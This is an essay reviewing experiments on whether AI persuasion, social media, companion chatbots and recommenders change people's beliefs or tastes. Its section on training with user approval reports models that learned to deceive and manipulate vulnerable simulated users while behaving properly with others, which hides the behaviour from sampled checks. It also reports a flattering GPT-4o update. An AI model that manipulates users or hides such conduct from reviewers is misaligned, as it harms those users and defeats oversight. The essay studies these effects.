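The largest experiments on persuasion suggest that AI changes people's opinions by giving them information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers randomly assigned the model's strategy. Compared with a control group, models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, while models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved it by 8.3. Appeals to the listener's moral values moved it less than either, and tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point on average.

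Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the claims did not have to be true. Overall, 81 percent of them were accurate, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time when the researchers told it to use facts, and 78 percent of the time otherwise. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive.

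Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the role of volume by limiting the AI to human message length and speed. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote about 54 in a minute and a half, and the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further. With the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. People also felt less understood by the limited AI, though this rating fell only about half as much as their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned.

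Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly they felt their partner had made things up. This matches Stigler and Becker's account of advertising, in which a false claim can work as well as a true one.

Agreement with a policy mixes belief and taste. Someone who comes to support a fuel tax may have learned how much pollution it would prevent, or may have started to care more about pollution. A fact about sick children could have both effects. The researchers did not measure belief and taste separately, and they acknowledge that a large number of arguments may also just make a case look strong.

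The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading is consistent with either description, because people forget facts and also lose enthusiasm.

### Signing a petition and choosing a book

Information seems to matter less for what people do than for what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies tested, the ones that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. Giving information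 about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures.

| Strategy | Increase in the share who signed |
|---|---|
| All the strategies combined | 23.7 points |
| Helping the person plan how to act | 21.2 points |
| Asking for small commitments, then larger ones | 20.6 points |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 points |

Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose most among those who already did. A supporter may sign without having learned anything or come to care more. In Stigler and Becker's terms, a concrete plan lowers the shadow price of acting. Another strategy asked people to imagine regretting not signing, which raises the shadow price of refusing, much as guilt did for the daughter in Becker's example. An economist can therefore explain the rise in signing without assuming that tastes changed,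 but the explanation depends on shadow prices that nobody measured.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to measuring what people wanted. They secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored, then let 2,012 readers choose a book to keep. When readers used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one. When a chatbot tried to sell them the sponsored books, 61.2 percent did. When a chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent chose one, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote.

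The researchers then offered each reader a dollar in place of the book. About a third kept the book, and readers who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were no more likely to give it up. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and by 1 percentage point in the search group.

Most of those who had kept their books still wanted them, but this does not necessarily mean that the chatbot had given them a new taste. Learning that a seller paid for a recommendation does not show that anything in it was false. Many books in a large catalog may also suit a reader about equally well, so a small push can decide which one she picks. The dollar offer measures whether she wants the book more than a dollar, not whether she wants it more than the book she would have found alone.

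### Social media habits and self-control

People may use their phones heavily because past use makes present use more attractive, or because they give in to temptations they had planned to resist. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) designed an experiment to separate these two causes. They recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

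One randomly chosen group learned that, starting three weeks later, they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. The payments lasted three weeks. The researchers also let a random group set daily time limits on their own apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not immediately override a limit they had reached.

| What the researchers observed | Result | What it measures |
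|---|---|---|
| Use while the payments lasted | 56 minutes a day less | Response to price |
| Use in the three weeks after the payments ended | 19 minutes a day less | Habit |
| Use in the three weeks after that | 12 minutes a day less | How slowly the habit returns |
| Use between the announcement and the first payment | Little or no change | Whether people act on their knowledge of the habit |
| Use by people who could set limits | 22 minutes a day less | Self-control problems |

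Once the payments stopped, both groups faced the same price again, so the remaining difference must come from what they had done while the payments lasted. The limits test whether people expect to follow their own plans, because someone who does has no use for them. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78 percent of those who could set binding ones kept using them to the end. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

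Allcott and colleagues' model treats habit almost exactly as the theory of rational addiction does, with a stock of past use inside a fixed utility function. The habit result therefore fits the stable-tastes rule. Self-control is different. If x is time on the apps and u is the utility a person assigns to it in advance, she chooses at the time as if her utility were

u + γx,

where γ measures temptation. When γ is zero, she has one ranking and sticks to it. When it is positive, she ranks the same evening differently at noon and at nine o'clock. An economist could call γ the effort of resisting and keep a single ranking, as with the man who stays out of the bar, but she would have to explain why that effort doesn't count in the plans people make.

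The small response before the payments began is also hard to reconcile with rational addiction, because it suggests that participants did little to plan around their habit. They predicted quite accurately that the payments would have lasting effects, but they cut their use in advance by only 12 percent as much as the model predicts for people who act on such knowledge.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that, without self-control problems, use would fall by 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent. This exceeds the 22-minute reduction from the limits because giving in also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of demand and comes from volunteers in the first months of the pandemic.

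The experiment changed the price of using the apps but not the programs that choose the posts, so it cannot show how much of the habit those programs create. Courts have nonetheless begun to decide such questions. A Brookings policy brief (2026), which draws on the same experiment, notes that a March 2026 decision found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

There is less evidence that people form habits with chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the study ended, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group. About half of the participants shared their usage records, which showed no clear difference between the groups. The longer break may have changed how people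 thought of their AI use more than how much they used it.

The longer break also made people slightly less lonely and led them to see more people in person. This could happen even if their tastes stayed the same. With the chatbot blocked, the easiest way to get a recipe or an idea for work may be to ask someone, which also means spending time with them. Some participants described asking other people for this kind of help.

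A trial of a companion chatbot found even less sign of habit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent three weeks either talking to the chatbot or playing word games. At a follow-up four weeks later, 22 percent of the chatbot group said they had continued after the study, compared with 62 percent of the word-game group.

### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

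Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction one can change without the other. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether this also happens when people use AI companions. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

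At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because the warm versions had lost some of their appeal and the cold ones had gained some. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and increased faster with the warm versions. After the month, people who had talked to the warm versions were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. The researchers found no benefit to their emotional or social health.

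For about 23 percent of people, the desire to continue with their AI grew over the month while their enjoyment of it fell, and for 45 percent both grew. The 23 percent includes people who would have shown this pattern with any version. The warm versions added about one such person for every 23 who used them, or roughly 4 percentage points.

The measures of wanting are also indirect, mainly what people said about their sadness and their plans. The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Many did, but on average the warm and cold versions did not clearly differ on this measure.

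Even if people clearly came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, that would not refute stable tastes, because tolerance and reinforcement produce the same pattern in Becker and Murphy's theory. Suppose an evening with the chatbot is worth 8 to someone in the first week, and an evening without it is worth 5. By the fourth week, these values have fallen to 7 and 2. She enjoys the chatbot less (tolerance), but the benefit of using it rather than going without has grown from 3 to 5 (reinforcement). A single unchanging utility function that takes her past use into account can produce all four values.

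To tell this apart from a craving that brings her nothing, researchers would need to compare her evenings with and without the chatbot. They could block it on randomly chosen days and ask her how each evening went. If she wanted it more each week while the difference between evenings with and without it shrank, her growing desire would no longer reflect any benefit to her.

In the trial, the warm versions looked best after a single conversation, which is when engineers usually collect ratings. A reward function fitted to those ratings would overstate how much people like warmth after a month.

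### Learning what a chatbot is good for

People can also come to prefer AI because they learn what it is like. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them one or the other. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it later, including those who had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

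An economist would first suspect that people had learned something about the AI. Someone who expected it to be cold and found it patient has a reason to choose it next time, even if she still thinks a human would be better. The experiments can test this explanation because participants rated each kind of partner on support, judgment, confidentiality and advice beforehand, and rated their own partner on the same four qualities afterward. If people whose ratings did not improve became just as willing to return, learning about those qualities would not be enough to explain the change.

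Flattery from an AI seems to influence people more by making them feel understood than through the advice it gives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal problems for three weeks with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group used no AI. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeable AI became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family. This shift was associated with feeling understood, but not with feeling more certain of their views.

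They also rated their social lives slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70, although they spent as much time with other people. Their friends presumably had not changed, so one might say that their standards had, which is close to what most people mean by a change in taste. But the stable-tastes account can explain this too, since being easily understood by a machine could make the same evening with a friend less satisfying, just as a new ad can make old shoes look shabby.

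### Recommenders in simulation and in the field

Concern about systems that change the people they learn from began largely with recommender systems, and the early evidence came from simulations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared recommenders trained with and without a penalty for shifting simulated users' preferences. In one comparison, the scores depend heavily on which preferences are used to calculate them.

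| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The preferences they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender did best when scored by the preferences it had helped to create, and worse than nothing when scored by the original ones. This illustrates the influence incentive. If users grow fonder of whatever they watch and mildly enjoy, a recommender can score well with little skill by showing them the same thing repeatedly. But the researchers wrote the rule for how users change into the simulation, so the scores show what a recommender would do to people who change that way, not whether real people do.

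Field experiments have real users, but few measure taste. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more recommendations for one kind of title, such as films instead of series. The experiment shows how recommendations affect what people watch while those recommendations are on the screen. An economist would say the recommendations make some titles easier to find. To look for a change in taste, Netflix would have to restore the usual recommendations and see whether viewing stayed different.

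A lasting change in users' behavior might not mean that their tastes have changed, because the recommender is learning too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. People's behavior changed during the campaign, the algorithm learned from the change, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Much of the lasting change was in what the platform showed people, but someone looking only at their behavior could have concluded that their tastes had changed.

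In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya switched users of the social network X between a chronological feed and one selected by the platform's algorithm. According to *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), turning the algorithm on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back.

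This result could reflect continued exposure rather than a lasting change in the person. Users started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on and kept following them after it was off, so they still received much of the same material. Turning the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. Those attitudes are arguably closer to tastes than opinions on current issues are, so information is a more likely explanation than a change in tastes. A stricter test would also restore each user's original list of accounts.

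### Training on users' approval

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings could influence them more directly than a recommender, because it writes the material itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded such behavior. When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, so an engineer checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

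These users were also simulated. The experiment is good evidence of what the training rewards and what the models can learn, but it can't show how many real people are vulnerable or whether manipulation would leave them with different beliefs, habits or tastes.

The closest real case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Decoder (2025) reported that the training had given too much weight to immediate thumbs-up ratings.

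The OpenAI episode shows that training on approval can produce a flattering model outside a simulation. It is weaker evidence that the model changed anyone, because people can approve of flattery without their tastes having changed. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people had short conversations with three unlabeled chatbots, and 55 percent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Giving people too much of what they already like is a different fault from changing what they like, although the ratings may look the same. The evidence is also limited because OpenAI withdrew the update after a few days and there was no comparison group.

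### Measurements still missing

There is strong evidence that AI systems change what people believe. The findings most likely to show an influence on something other than beliefs are the petition signatures, the temptation to use social media and the growing wish for a companion that people enjoy less. An economist could still explain each of these by an unmeasured cost or a stock of past experience, and the existing data would not rule that out.

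To study persuasion, researchers could ask the same people about facts and values separately, before and after a conversation. They could then correct every false claim and measure how much of the change in people's behavior remains. The conspiracy experiment showed how correcting the claims affected belief, while the book experiment followed a real choice but corrected no facts. If people's beliefs returned to their old level but their choices did not, information alone could not explain the choices.

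Studies of recommenders have not measured what people choose months later from a menu that the system did not arrange. Two people who had used different feeds could each pick from the same films or articles, with the same descriptions and no record of past clicks. Any difference in their choices would then come from the people rather than the menu, although researchers would still have to separate taste from skill and knowledge.

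The influence incentive itself needs to be tested with real users. A company could randomly assign consenting users either to a chatbot that keeps learning from their ratings or to one that stays fixed, and have both groups rate the same set of old answers every month. If the first group's ratings of those answers drifted toward the style of its own chatbot and the second group's did not, the training would have changed the people whose ratings guide it.

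Researchers could also ask participants, at the start and again at the end, whether they would welcome the change under study. Someone who hoped to become less shy by talking to a chatbot and someone who dreaded growing attached to it might finish the month with identical scores for wanting and liking. Their answers to this question would help researchers judge whether the chatbot had helped them, though not whether their tastes had changed.
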